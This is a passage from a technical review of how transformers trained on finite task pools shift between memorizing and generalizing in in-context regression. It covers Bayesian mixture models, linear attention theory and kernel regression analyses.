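Wurgaft and colleagues make the switch gradual and put numbers on it. Their model predicts a transformer's output as a weighted average of the outputs of dMMSE and ridge:

$$f(S) = p\,f_{\text{dMMSE}}(S) + (1-p)\,f_{\text{ridge}}(S), \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}.$$

The log-odds $\eta$ depend on the number of training steps $N$ and on the pool. With $C$ for the complexity of a predictor, because $K$ already stands for the number of examples, they are

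$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta C, \qquad \Delta C = \ln 2\,\big(C_{\text{dMMSE}}^{\beta} - C_{\text{ridge}}^{\beta}\big).$$

Each part has its own interpretation:

- **Loss gap, $\Delta L$.** This is ridge's average loss on pool tasks minus dMMSE's. It is the evidence that an ideal learner would gain for dMMSE from each unit of data.
- **Effective data, $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$.** Neural networks learn less from each step as training continues. The researchers assume that the loss approaches its final value as a power law, with a remaining excess of $A/N^\alpha$ after $N$ steps. Adding this excess over all steps gives a quantity proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$, which they use as the effective number of samples. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, four times as many steps would count as only twice as much evidence.
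- **Complexity, $C$.** The prior probability of a predictor is proportional to $2^{-C^\beta}$, so a predictor that takes more bits to describe starts with lower odds. The exponent $\beta$ adjusts how strongly a transformer penalizes those bits.

The model is called hierarchical because it has two levels of Bayesian inference. Training determines the probability of each predictor, and each predictor infers the task from the prompt.

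The ideal measure of a predictor's complexity would be its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces its outputs. No algorithm can compute this in general, so Wurgaft and colleagues use compressed file size as an upper bound. For each predictor, they remove comments and unnecessary spaces from the Python code, compress the code and any stored numbers with four standard programs, and take the smallest compressed size as $C$. Ridge needs only a few lines of code, while dMMSE also needs the table of pool vectors, which grows in proportion to $M$.

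The two predictors have equal weight when $\eta=0$, which happens after

$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta C}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

steps. Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5 and that the table of vectors makes up almost all of $C_{\text{dMMSE}}$. Going from 64 to 256 tasks quadruples the table and doubles the penalty, so the crossover comes four times later. If the loss gap also falls by a tenth, it comes almost five times later. The time to switch then grows faster than the pool, which is the superlinear growth that Wurgaft and colleagues predicted and then observed in the urn game.

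### What the fit shows

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on 72 combinations of setting, prompt length, task dimension and network width. For each combination, they trained 11 transformers on pools of 4 to 4,096 tasks and fitted one set of values for $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the predictions of all 11 throughout training. They fitted on 80 percent of the pairs of pool size and training step and kept the rest for checking. An earlier method that fits a separate weight to every pair would often have needed over 900 parameters.

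In regression, the blended predictions matched the transformers' with a mean $R^2$ of 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. In the urn game, the mean rank correlation was also 0.97, and in classification the mean agreement was 0.92. All three parameters were necessary. Without $\alpha$, the formula predicted that models would memorize much too quickly, and without $\beta$, it penalized complexity far too heavily.

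In regression, the weight $p$ also had a correlation of 0.99 with the relative distance score, although the researchers did not fit the formula to that score. A blend with weight $p$ has error $(p-u)^2\Delta + E$, where $u$ is the relative distance and $\Delta$ and $E$ are the quantities introduced with it. The best weight at every point is therefore $u$, so a good fit to the predictions largely guarantees a good match with the score.

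A single three-parameter curve describes how $u$ changes across a grid of pool sizes and training times, which is the strength of the result. However, the held-out points came from the same grid, so they tested only interpolation, not predictions for longer training or larger pools. The longer urn runs were a harder test, and the last switches in them came later than predicted.

Wurgaft and colleagues varied the width of the layers that process each position separately, using widths of 32, 256 and 512, and found that wider networks memorized more. The formula reproduced this with a $\beta$ that fell roughly exponentially with width, which they interpret as a weaker penalty on complexity in larger networks. But the formula does not predict $\beta$ from the width, so they had to train networks of each width and then fit it. A storage limit would also lead wider networks to memorize more.

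Other experiments show a weaker effect of network size. Carroll and colleagues found that the threshold rose only slightly with size across four two-layer architectures. Widening the main model of Raventós and colleagues did not measurably change its threshold. If width reliably weakened the penalty on complexity, the wider model should also have memorized larger pools.

### Does file size measure what is hard for a transformer?

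A short program can be harder for a transformer to carry out than a long table is to use. Wurgaft and colleagues met this problem in classification with 16-dimensional items. With few items, the transformers were close to the memorizing predictor even though the two predictors had almost the same loss. The formula should then favour the simpler predictor, but the two compressed files were about the same size.

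The transformers evidently learned to memorize a few items more easily than to search the prompt for a matching item and copy its label. To reproduce this, the researchers multiplied the code size of the copying predictor by five in the three 16-dimensional conditions. Even then, the formula gave memorization too little weight for some small pools. The factor of five is effectively an extra parameter, which the researchers chose by hand after seeing the mismatch.

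The local learning coefficient avoids this problem because it is measured on the network itself. In regression, it was correctly lower for dMMSE than for ridge when pools were very small, although a file containing ridge's code should always be smaller than one containing dMMSE's code and a table. However, it can be measured only after a network has learned a solution, so it cannot give the complexity of dMMSE for $2^{15}$ tasks if no network ever reaches that predictor.

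File size also depends on numerical precision. A table of vectors saved at 32 bits per number takes about ten times as much space as one saved at 3.3 bits, which would be enough to improve on ridge late in a prompt. The fitted $\beta$ can absorb part of this difference, so its value is hard to interpret.

An experiment by Turnbull and Simon challenges the file-size argument more directly. They trained 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 tasks. The pools differed mainly in their fourth cumulant, which measures one way a distribution departs from a Gaussian. Models memorized earliest on the ordinary pool of Gaussian draws and later on a pool with a reduced fourth cumulant. On a pool with a fourth cumulant of zero, the model stayed close to ridge throughout the run.

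All these pools had 256 vectors of the same length, so their uncompressed tables take up the same space. In the pools with reduced or zero fourth cumulants, every vector had an opposite partner, so a program would need to store only half of them. By description length, those pools should have been easier to memorize, yet the transformers memorized them later or not at all. The dMMSE losses for the pools differed slightly, but Turnbull and Simon judged that this did not explain the differences in timing. Unlike the number of stored bits, a measure such as $\lambda$ could in principle reflect such differences between pools of the same size.

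### More than two candidates

The hierarchical model includes only two predictors, dMMSE and ridge. Wurgaft and colleagues apply it after an initial phase of training, because transformers resemble neither predictor early on. A mixture of the two then described their transformers well, but other settings require more predictors. Gibson and colleagues needed four for Markov chains, two that memorize and two that generalize. Wurgaft and colleagues think their model could be extended to such cases.

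A blend of known predictors may also misdescribe what a network does. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that, in a classification task, transformers that had lost their in-context learning ended with a hybrid strategy that used both their weights and the prompt. An average of the outputs of a purely memorizing predictor and a purely generalizing one may not behave like such a hybrid.

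The regression formula also uses the same weight $p$ for every prompt and every position. A learner unsure whether a task came from the pool would revise that weight as it saw more examples. After 15 pairs from a task in a pool of 512, the labels are typically thousands of times more likely under the pool than under the Gaussian, so such a learner would rely almost entirely on dMMSE, even if it started with a small $p$. On a new task, it would move toward ridge. The researchers fitted the formula only to prompts from pool tasks and left new tasks for later work, so the fit does not show whether a fixed weight also describes the models on new tasks.

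### Both accounts predict eventual memorization

In the free-energy formula, $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, so any positive loss gap eventually outweighs any complexity gap. In the hierarchical model, $N^{1-\alpha}$ also grows without limit if $\alpha < 1$. Both accounts therefore predict that a network able to represent dMMSE will approach it at every finite pool size, given enough training.

The runs of Wurgaft and colleagues that levelled off short of dMMSE do not fit this prediction. Their formula allows one exception, when the pool is so large that the two predictors almost coincide. That exception does not cover ridge-like models at $2^{15}$ tasks in eight dimensions, where dMMSE still has a clear advantage late in the prompt. For those models the predicted time could be extremely long, but it is finite. Gibson and colleagues instead explain their upper threshold by a limit on representation,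 above which the network can no longer reliably encode and retrieve any of the chains. A combined account would need both a preference for simplicity and a limit on what the network can represent.

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) can be used to check how much of the delay comes from the data alone. It studies the same problem as the urn game and derives when each predictor should emerge, without fitted parameters or an estimate of Kolmogorov complexity. For an ideal Bayesian learner, the excess loss from not yet knowing the pool is about the number of free parameters in the pool divided by twice the number of training tokens. Learning to memorize therefore requires many more training tokens than the pool has parameters. The general predictor has the same number of parameters however many topics there are, so with enough topics a learner can acquire it first. One-layer transformers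 followed both predictions closely.

If the same rule applied to regression, models should memorize much larger pools than they do. A pool of $2^{15}$ tasks contains about 262,000 numbers, and the main model of Raventós and colleagues trained on about two billion labels in a standard run, nearly 8,000 per number. That would be ample data for an ideal learner to learn the pool, so the transformers were limited by how they learned or by what they could represent. In the hierarchical model, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ summarize this inefficiency but do not explain it.

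### Why ridge, and not a partly memorized pool?

A storage limit alone would leave a network with as many pool vectors as it can hold. The trade-off gives a different result. Suppose a network stores $m$ of the $M$ vectors and treats the other tasks as draws from the Gaussian. Let each stored vector add $c$ to $\lambda$ and lower the loss by $g$ on sequences from its own task. Every task appears in a fraction $1/M$ of the sequences, so compared with ridge the free energy changes by

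$$m\left(c\log n - \frac{n\,g}{M}\right).$$

This expression is proportional to $m$, so the best choice is to store nothing (ridge) while the bracket is positive and the whole pool (dMMSE) once it is negative. A network with room for thousands of vectors could therefore still behave like ridge, which a storage limit cannot explain. The hierarchical model with $\beta$ below 1 strengthens this all-or-nothing preference, because each additional vector adds less complexity than the one before.

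The argument assumes that all vectors take the same capacity to store and are equally useful, but real networks don't fit this assumption exactly. In the Markov chain experiments, Gibson and colleagues estimated that networks memorized a shrinking share of the pool as it grew, which an all-or-nothing choice would not produce.

The trade-off also predicts two training patterns that a storage limit does not. A network with enough room for the pool should still pass through ridge, and should do so later and for longer as the pool grows. When the pool is so small that dMMSE is the simpler solution, the network should skip ridge. Carroll and colleagues saw both patterns in models of a single size. The effect of weight decay on the threshold in the 2023 experiments is also consistent with the trade-off, although neither formula includes weight decay.

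Neither account derives ridge from the properties of the network. Wurgaft and colleagues include it as one of two candidates because it is optimal for the distribution that produced the pool, and Carroll and colleagues identify it from the behaviour of trained models. A full explanation would also need to show that no other predictor of similar complexity has a lower loss on pool tasks. For example, using ridge's formula with the pool's own mean and covariance would need only 44 extra numbers in eight dimensions, however many tasks the pool contained.

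## What does a model learn when it cannot represent the memorizing predictor?

Some models can learn a pool's mean and covariance but cannot store its individual vectors. The best-studied example is linear attention, which drops the softmax from a transformer's attention layer and usually also omits the layers that process each position separately. The resulting model is simple enough for exact calculation, and Turnbull and Simon note that most theoretical analyses of in-context learning use it.

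### One gradient step with a learned matrix

Put the $K$ example inputs in the rows of $X$ and their labels in $\mathbf y$. (In this section $K$ counts the example pairs and leaves out the new input $x$.) Linear attention gives example $i$ the weight $x^\top\Gamma x_i/K$ and adds up the labels with these weights:

$$\hat y = \frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(x^\top\Gamma x_i)\,y_i = \frac{x^\top\,\Gamma\,X^\top\mathbf y}{K}.$$

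Training sets the $D\times D$ matrix $\Gamma$, which is then the same for every prompt.

One step of gradient descent gives the same formula. At $w=0$, the squared error $\lVert\mathbf y-Xw\rVert^2/2K$ has gradient $-X^\top\mathbf y/K$, so a step of size $\Gamma$ gives $\hat w=\Gamma X^\top\mathbf y/K$. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) shows that a single layer of linear attention is equivalent to this one-step method when some of its parameters are fixed at zero.

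In linear attention, doubling all the labels in a prompt doubles the prediction. The memorizing predictor, dMMSE, does not scale this way because its estimate is an average of pool vectors and cannot grow beyond them, so no choice of $\Gamma$ reproduces it. Ridge regression does scale with the labels, but linear attention can only approximate it because the matrix $(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}$ changes with the prompt and $\Gamma$ does not.

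### Why only the second moment of the pool matters

Wu and colleagues calculate the expected loss for Gaussian tasks. The same steps work for a fixed pool. Take standard Gaussian inputs and a single task $w$. The average of $X^\top\mathbf y/K$ over prompts is $w$, and the average of its product with itself is

$$\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{X^\top\mathbf y}{K}\,\frac{\mathbf y^\top X}{K}\right]=\frac{K+1}{K}\,ww^\top+\frac{\lVert w\rVert^2+\sigma^2}{K}\,I.$$

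The second term comes from having only $K$ noisy examples, and it shrinks as the prompt gets longer. Expanding the squared error $\lVert\hat w-w\rVert^2$ and adding the label noise gives the loss on task $w$:

$$L_w=\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Gamma\left[\tfrac{K+1}{K}ww^\top+\tfrac{\lVert w\rVert^2+\sigma^2}{K}I\right]\Gamma^\top\right)-2\operatorname{tr}(\Gamma ww^\top)+\lVert w\rVert^2+\sigma^2,$$

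where $\operatorname{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Since $\lVert w\rVert^2=\operatorname{tr}(ww^\top)$, the task enters only through the matrix $ww^\top$, and nothing squares or otherwise transforms that matrix. Averaging the loss over the pool therefore just replaces $ww^\top$ with its average, the second-moment matrix

$$S=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_mw_m^\top.$$

Setting the gradient of the averaged loss to zero gives the best matrix for the pool:

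$$\Gamma^*=K\,S\,\big((K+1)S+(\operatorname{tr}S+\sigma^2)I\big)^{-1}.$$

For $D=8$, $S$ contains 36 distinct numbers, whether the pool has 20 tasks or a million. Two pools with the same $S$ have the same loss for every $\Gamma$, so they lead to the same model.

Linear attention can therefore learn the same predictor from a tiny pool as from unlimited tasks. One such pool consists of the 16 vectors of length $\sqrt 8$ that point in both directions along the eight coordinate axes. Their second-moment matrix is the identity, as it is for standard Gaussian tasks. Given enough sequences, linear attention trained on these 16 tasks learns the same $\Gamma$ as it would with a new Gaussian task in every sequence, and it does equally well on both kinds of task. By contrast, dMMSE needs only two or three example pairs to tell the 16 tasks apart.

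For an ordinary random pool, $S$ differs from the identity by chance, and that difference is all linear attention can memorize. In a direction where $S$ has variance $s$, the best step size is $Ks/((K+1)s+\operatorname{tr}S+\sigma^2)$. With $D=8$, $\sigma^2=0.25$ and $K=15$, this is 0.62 for unlimited tasks. A pool of 64 tasks typically has variances between about 0.4 and 1.8, so its step sizes range from about 0.4 to 0.7 and are larger where the pool varies more. A pool of four tasks has no variance in four of the eight directions, so the step size there is zero and the model ignores whatever the prompt contains about them.

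By a rough calculation for the same setting, fitting these chance differences lowers the loss on pool tasks by only about $5/M$, or 0.005 for a pool of 1,024, out of a total loss of 3.3. At that point in the prompt, dMMSE's loss is about 0.3 lower than ridge's.

*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (PNAS, 2025) keeps one more set of parameters, which multiply the average squared label. Its supplement proves that the loss then depends on the pool through its mean as well as its second moment. The 16-task pool above has a mean of zero, so it still gives the same loss as unlimited tasks.

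### How close one step comes to ridge

Wu and colleagues let the inputs have any covariance $H$ and draw tasks with variance $\psi^2$ in every direction. The best matrix is then

$$\Gamma^*=\left(\frac{\operatorname{tr}H+\sigma^2/\psi^2}{K}\,I+\frac{K+1}{K}\,H\right)^{-1}.$$

With very long prompts it approaches $H^{-1}$, and the single step recovers the true weight vector. With short prompts the first term keeps the step small.

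They then ask how many tasks a model needs to learn this matrix from data. They train from a fixed initial $\Gamma$ on one sequence from each of $T$ independent tasks, lowering the step size geometrically. The excess loss over $\Gamma^*$ has two parts. The first shrinks exponentially, as it would if each training step used the exact distribution of sequences. The second comes from random variation between sequences and is at most of order $D^2/T$, up to logarithmic factors. Here $D^2$ is the number of entries in $\Gamma$ and represents the worst case. When most of the variance of the inputs lies in a few directions, $D^2$ is replaced by an effective dimension that can be much smaller.

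Here $T$ is the number of both tasks and sequences, because each task appears only once. In a reused pool, the two numbers differ. Adding sequences then reduces the random error in $\Gamma$ toward zero, but $\Gamma$ approaches the best matrix for the pool rather than for the Gaussian. The excess loss on new tasks stops falling at a level set by $M$, again about $5/M$ in the example above. The $D^2/T$ bound therefore does not give the number of tasks a fixed pool needs.

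Wu and colleagues also prove that the trained model is nearly as good as ridge on new tasks. If test prompts are about as long as training prompts, its error above the label noise is within a constant factor of ridge's. The proof requires that the signal in the labels, $\psi^2\operatorname{tr}H$, is at most of the same order as the noise. In the 2023 experiments of Raventós and colleagues, the signal variance is 8 and the noise variance 0.25, so the theorem does not apply to that setting. The exact formulas show how much worse one step does there. These are expected squared errors on new tasks, including the noise:

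| Example pairs | Ridge | One step, best $\Gamma$ for this length | One step, $\Gamma$ trained on 15 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| 7 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| 15 | 0.55 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.93 | 1.7 |

Ridge corrects for the particular inputs in the prompt, while one gradient step relies on $X^\top X/K$ being close to its average, which requires many more than 15 examples in eight dimensions. The last column shows that a fixed step size $\Gamma$ suited to 15 pairs does worse with four pairs than always predicting zero, which has an error of 8.25. Wu and colleagues saw the same effect in simulations with $D=20$ and training prompts of 40 examples, where the gap to ridge widened as the test prompts got shorter.

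The transformers in the 2023 experiments came close to ridge at every prompt length, so they must have computed something better than one such step. Wu and colleagues also tested a three-layer transformer, with $D=20$, 40 examples, 64 sequences per task, and inputs whose variance fell steeply from one direction to the next. Its error approached ridge's as the number of tasks grew, as the theory for one step suggests, although the theorem does not cover such a network.

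### Where linear attention starts to generalize

The *PNAS* paper treats a reused pool directly. Each sequence draws its task from $M$ fixed vectors, and the model fits a fixed set of $N$ sequences as closely as it can. To get exact results, the theory lets the dimension grow without limit and holds three ratios constant:

- **$K/D$.** Estimating $D$ unknown weights takes a number of examples proportional to $D$.
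- **$M/D$.** Estimating the covariance of the tasks takes a number of tasks proportional to $D$.
- **$N/D^2$.** $\Gamma$ has about $D^2$ entries, so training takes a number of sequences proportional to $D^2$.

In this limit, formulas give the error on new tasks and on pool tasks. Some steps in their derivation are heuristic, but simulations, mostly at $D=100$, match the formulas closely.

The gap between the two errors serves as the measure of generalization. Ridge has a gap of zero, since it makes no use of the pool. For linear attention the gap falls as the pool grows, and in the limit of long prompts and many sequences it has a sharp corner at $M=D$. With $\rho$ for the ratio of noise variance to signal variance, and measured in units of the signal variance, the gap is

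$$\Big(1-\frac MD\Big)\Big(1+\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\cdot\frac{KD}{N}\Big)\quad\text{for }M<D,$$

and zero for $M>D$. (The paper prints the second ratio upside down, as $N/KD$, but the limit of its general formula is the one given here.)

A pool of $M<D$ vectors spans only $M$ directions, and a new task has a fraction $1-M/D$ of its squared length outside them. The model misses that part, which explains the first factor. The second factor comes from the noise. Outside the pool's directions, $X^\top\mathbf y/K$ contains only small random values during training, and a model that fits its training data exactly can end up with large, arbitrary entries of $\Gamma$ there. These entries multiply the real signal that a new task has in those directions. Longer training prompts make the random values smaller and the arbitrary entries larger, so at a fixed $N$ the error on new tasks can grow without limit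 as the prompts get longer. The researchers describe this as a peculiarity of training without a penalty on large entries.

Away from the limit, the corner becomes a smooth decline. For large pools, the gap shrinks in proportion to $D/M$, while dMMSE's gap shrinks far more slowly. Linear attention can generalize from a few multiples of $D$ tasks because learning 36 numbers about a pool takes far fewer tasks than covering an eight-dimensional space.

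As the number of sequences $N$ grows, the error first falls, then rises to a peak at $N=D^2$ and falls again, a pattern called double descent. At the peak, the model has just enough parameters to fit every training label exactly, noise included, and small changes in the data change $\Gamma$ drastically. Penalizing large entries of $\Gamma$ flattens the peak.

### Checks on full transformers

The same paper reports that the error of softmax transformers also peaks as $N$ grows. Across several architectures, the point where the network could no longer fit its training data exactly grew as $D$ to a power between 1.66 and 2.13, near the predicted power of 2. But the peak depends on reusing a fixed set of sequences, and the researchers consider it unlikely in training that uses fresh data throughout. Raventós and colleagues generated new sequences at every step, and the number of sequences in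 their standard run was about two million times $D^2$, so double descent does not affect their results.

To test the transition in pool size, the researchers trained two-block softmax transformers with $D=20$, 40 and 80, $K=D$ examples and $N=10D^2$ sequences. Plotted against $M/D$, the gap followed nearly the same curve for all three dimensions and approached zero at a ratio below 1. The researchers suggest that the richer architecture needs fewer tasks than linear attention.

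However, a small gap can mean something else, because a model that always predicts zero also has nearly the same error on new tasks and pool tasks. At $D=20$, these networks had roughly 4,400 weights and saw only 4,000 different sequences. The much larger networks of Raventós and colleagues, trained on far more data, nearly matched dMMSE with 64 tasks in eight dimensions, or $M/D=8$, a ratio far beyond linear attention's transition. The small transformers probably had too little data or too few weights to learn the pool vectors, which would leave them close to the linear theory.

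The theory does better on scaling. In the 2023 experiments that varied the dimension, the task diversity threshold was close to $2{,}000D$ each time. Linear attention's transition is also proportional to $D$, but it occurs at $D$ itself. It is unclear how much this similarity means, because the proportionality could have different causes in the two cases. Linear attention misses some directions altogether below its transition, while a transformer below its threshold does not miss directions in this way and is moving toward dMMSE. Also, three pool sizes spaced by factors of two do not firmly establish that the transformer's threshold is proportional to $D$.

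### When new tasks differ from the pool

So far, the new tasks have come from the same distribution as the pool. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) instead draw the pool from a Gaussian with one covariance and the new tasks from a Gaussian with another. The pool again affects the results through its second-moment matrix.

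Their formula splits the error into a part that does not depend on the directions of the test tasks and a part that measures misalignment between the training and test tasks. The second part is largest for test tasks in directions where the training tasks varied little, because the step sizes above are smaller in those directions. If the training tasks vary equally in all directions, the error depends on the test tasks only through their total variance.

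Test error falls as the pool grows when the test tasks are well aligned with the training distribution. When they are poorly aligned, the error can rise steadily, or rise over some pool sizes and fall over others. A larger pool reflects the training distribution more accurately, which presumably includes underrepresenting the directions that matter for these test tasks.

Training on a distribution other than the test distribution can lower test error. Letey and colleagues calculated the error for tasks whose variance decreases across directions as a power law. With a small pool, test error was lower when the variance fell more steeply in training than in testing, because the model learned a few important directions well instead of many directions poorly. The advantage shrank as the pool grew, and too steep a fall in training increased the error.

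They also trained a two-layer softmax transformer with $D=20$ and tested it on a range of task distributions. The misalignment measure had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the test errors, compared with 0.98 for a simpler version of the measure and 0.39 for a common measure of similarity between matrices. Covariance therefore matters to this transformer much as it does to linear attention, at least when comparing errors across test distributions. The experiment did not check whether the transformer also used finer details of the pool.

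### Pools with a shared structure

If all tasks lie in a subspace of $r$ dimensions, learning the covariance means learning that subspace. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context* (Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima, 2026) analyses linear attention trained on a reused pool of such tasks. It finds that the trained matrix behaves like the solution of a simpler problem that depends on the pool only through $S$. For long prompts, the model projects the estimate $X^\top\mathbf y/K$ onto the subspace and adds two random errors. One depends on how typical the task is of the pool, and the other on how much of the estimate lies outside the subspace.

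The behaviour changes sharply at $M=r$ when training prompts are very long:

- **$M<r$.** The pool does not span the subspace. Making the tasks simpler, by lowering $r$, leaves the error on pool tasks unchanged, because the number of tasks is the limit.
- **$M>r$.** The model has found the whole subspace. In the noiseless limit its error on pool tasks is identical to its error on new tasks from the subspace, so it has learned nothing about the pool beyond the subspace. Lowering $r$ reduces both errors but raises the error on tasks from the full space.

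Finite prompts help with training. In the formula for $\Gamma^*$, the term $(\operatorname{tr}S+\sigma^2)I$ keeps the matrix invertible when $S$ has no variance in some directions. Its effect relative to $S$ shrinks as $1/K$, and with infinitely long prompts the loss no longer determines $\Gamma$ in those directions. Takanami and colleagues simulated this case by giving the model the exact task vectors in training. The error on new tasks from the subspace then did not fall, while with ordinary prompts it fell steadily as the prompts got longer.

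Their results rest on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics with a non-rigorous step, though simulations agree closely with the formulas. A one-layer softmax model with $D=20$ and a pool of 10 tasks also did better on pool tasks and new subspace tasks when $r$ was smaller. It showed no sharp transition, and it did worse than random guessing on tasks from the full space. The researchers attribute these differences to prompts that were too short for the predicted effects to appear.

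### What linear attention leaves out

Linear attention generalizes from a finite pool because it can specialize to the pool only by learning a slightly wrong covariance. Doing so lowers its training loss and adds little error on new tasks. A standard transformer can represent dMMSE, so this limit cannot explain why it stays near ridge with a large pool. Something in training would have to keep it from using the rest of the information in the pool.

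The theory also has no task diversity threshold. At every pool size, more sequences bring linear attention closer to the best $\Gamma$ for its pool. Turnbull and Simon point out that such models cannot behave like ridge regression and later stop, because they have no second solution to switch to. To show both stages, a model would need access to the pool's third and higher cumulants, which the 36 numbers in $S$ do not include.

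## Is ridge a partly learned version of the memorizing predictor?

Linear attention stays with its approximation of ridge because it can learn only the pool's mean and second-moment matrix. In November 2026, Turnbull and Simon published an analysis of kernel regression, which can represent dMMSE but is simple enough to calculate with. They found that kernel regression passes close to ridge on its way to dMMSE. They conclude that ridge is approximately dMMSE with its more complicated parts missing, rather than a rival solution.

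### Kernel regression and spectral bias

Kernel regression predicts the label of a new prompt from the labels of training prompts, and gives similar prompts more weight. It treats a prompt as one long list of numbers $z$. With $D=8$ and 16 example pairs, the list has 152 numbers. (In this section $K$ counts the example pairs and leaves out the new input, and $n$ counts training prompts.) A kernel $k(z,z')$ measures how similar two prompts are, for example with a bell curve of the distance between them. After $n$ training prompts, the prediction is

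$$f(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i\,k(z,z_i),$$

where the coefficients $a_i$ minimize the error on the training labels plus a penalty of strength $\delta$. This amounts to linear regression on a fixed list of features of the prompt. Training changes the weight of each feature but never the features themselves, whereas a transformer also learns its features.

For a given kernel and distribution of prompts, any target function splits into components, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ that determines how easily the kernel learns it. After $n$ prompts, the model has learned approximately a fraction $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\zeta)$ of component $i$, where $\zeta$ solves

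$$\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\zeta}+\frac{\delta}{\zeta}=n.$$

The fractions add up to at most $n$, so the number of training prompts limits how much the model can learn in total. Components with large eigenvalues take up this total first, whether or not they help predict the label. The kernels that Turnbull and Simon study depend only on the lengths of the two prompts and the angle between them. For these kernels, low-degree polynomials have the largest eigenvalues, so the model learns simple functions first, which is called spectral bias. In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved that very wide neural networks also learn along such components, each at its own rate, and that they learn low-degree ones more easily when the inputs lie on a sphere.

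### Writing dMMSE as a polynomial

The degree of a term is the number of input and label values it multiplies together. If every number in a prompt changes sign, each pool vector fits the examples exactly as well as before. The weights in dMMSE therefore stay the same and its prediction changes sign, so its expansion contains only terms of odd degree.

To find how much of a component dMMSE contains, we average the product of the two over training prompts. dMMSE gives the mean label for each prompt, so replacing it with the label $y$ leaves this average unchanged. The degree-one component is the new input $x$, and the average of $y\,x$ is the pool mean $\bar w$. The degree-three component multiplies $x$ by $X^\top\mathbf y$, which is about $Kw$ for a prompt from task $w$, so its average product with $y$ contains products of two entries of $w$, averaged over the pool. The degree-five component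 has two copies of $X^\top\mathbf y$ and gives products of three entries, and the degree-seven component gives products of four.

The pool's cumulants are what remains of each average after subtracting the part that lower-degree terms already account for. The first two are the mean and the covariance. The third, the average product of three deviations from the mean, measures skewness. In one dimension, the fourth is the average fourth power of the deviation minus three times the squared variance. It is $3-3=0$ for a standard Gaussian and $1-3=-2$ for a pool with only the slopes 1 and $-1$.

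| Degree | Ingredients | Pool statistic that first appears in full | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x$ | mean | predicts with the average pool task |
| 3 | $X^\top\mathbf y$ and $x$ | covariance | approximates ridge |
| 5 | two copies of $X^\top\mathbf y$, and $x$ | third cumulant | starts to favour pool tasks |
| 7 | three copies of $X^\top\mathbf y$, and $x$ | fourth cumulant | favours pool tasks more |

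From degree five on, the coefficients that involve cumulants shrink in proportion to $1/K$. With a long prompt, the degree-three term already recovers most of the task, so little error remains for the higher-degree terms to correct.

A direct Taylor expansion of the formulas gives the wrong coefficients, because the discarded terms overlap with the ones kept. For ridge in two dimensions with six pairs, Turnbull and Simon calculate that truncating the series at degree three makes the remaining term 43 percent too large.

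We can also cut off the cumulants instead of the degrees. Setting the third and higher cumulants to zero replaces the pool with a Gaussian that has the same mean $\bar w$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$. The dMMSE estimate then becomes

$$\big(X^\top X+\sigma^2\hat\Sigma^{-1}\big)^{-1}\big(X^\top\mathbf y+\sigma^2\hat\Sigma^{-1}\bar w\big),$$

which is ridge regression adjusted to the pool. This result is exact for any prompt length, whereas the degree-three polynomial only approximates ridge.

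### Three phases of learning

As the number of training prompts grows, kernel regression learns the terms in order of degree.

1. It learns the mean task and predicts $\bar w^\top x$ for every prompt.
2. It learns the degree-three term. With standard Gaussian inputs, its estimate is approximately
$$\hat w=\bar w+\frac{X^\top\mathbf y-K\bar w}{K+D+1}.$$
3. It learns terms of higher degree, which pull its estimate toward the pool vectors, and it approaches dMMSE.

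In the second phase, the average estimate for a prompt from task $w$ is $\bar w+\frac{K}{K+D+1}(w-\bar w)$. Dividing by $K+D+1$ instead of $K$ makes the estimate too short, but $X^\top\mathbf y$ varies so much between prompts that the shorter estimate has a lower squared error. The degree-three term has the same form as the predictor that linear attention learns. With $D=8$ and $K=16$, it recovers $16/25$, or 64 percent, of the true weight vector.

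A term of degree five corrects for the particular inputs in the prompt, using the difference between $X^\top X$ and its average. It recovers a further fraction of

$$\frac{K(D+1)}{(K+D+1)(K+D+3)}=\frac{16\cdot 9}{25\cdot 27}\approx 21\%.$$

That formula is an approximation for long prompts. Without label noise, the best combination of the two terms at this prompt length adds about 19 percent.

The learning budget explains how many prompts the second phase takes. The kernel learns the degree-two components before the degree-three term because their eigenvalues are larger, even though they contribute nothing to the prediction. There are about $K^2D^2/2$ of these components, one for each way to multiply two of the 128 numbers in the example inputs. That is about 8,000 in our setting, so the model needs about 8,000 prompts before it starts to approximate ridge. Doubling the prompt length would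 quadruple this number.

Diffusion models learn to generate data by removing noise from training examples. They can also generalize, producing new examples even though reproducing the training examples would minimize their training loss. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) analyses them with kernel ridge regression and finds a separate group of eigenvalues associated with memorization. A strong enough penalty, or stopping training early, keeps the model from learning the components with those eigenvalues.

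### Generalizing with fixed features

Exact kernel regression on $n$ prompts requires solving $n$ equations, so Turnbull and Simon could run it only up to about 50,000 prompts. With $D=5$, $K=7$ and 16 tasks, the measured errors followed the theory over this range. The theory also predicts that with far more data the error on new tasks rises again toward dMMSE's, and Turnbull and Simon extended the theoretical curve to $10^{12}$ prompts. To reach even the second phase, they used a kernel designed to leave out many components that do not affect the prediction.

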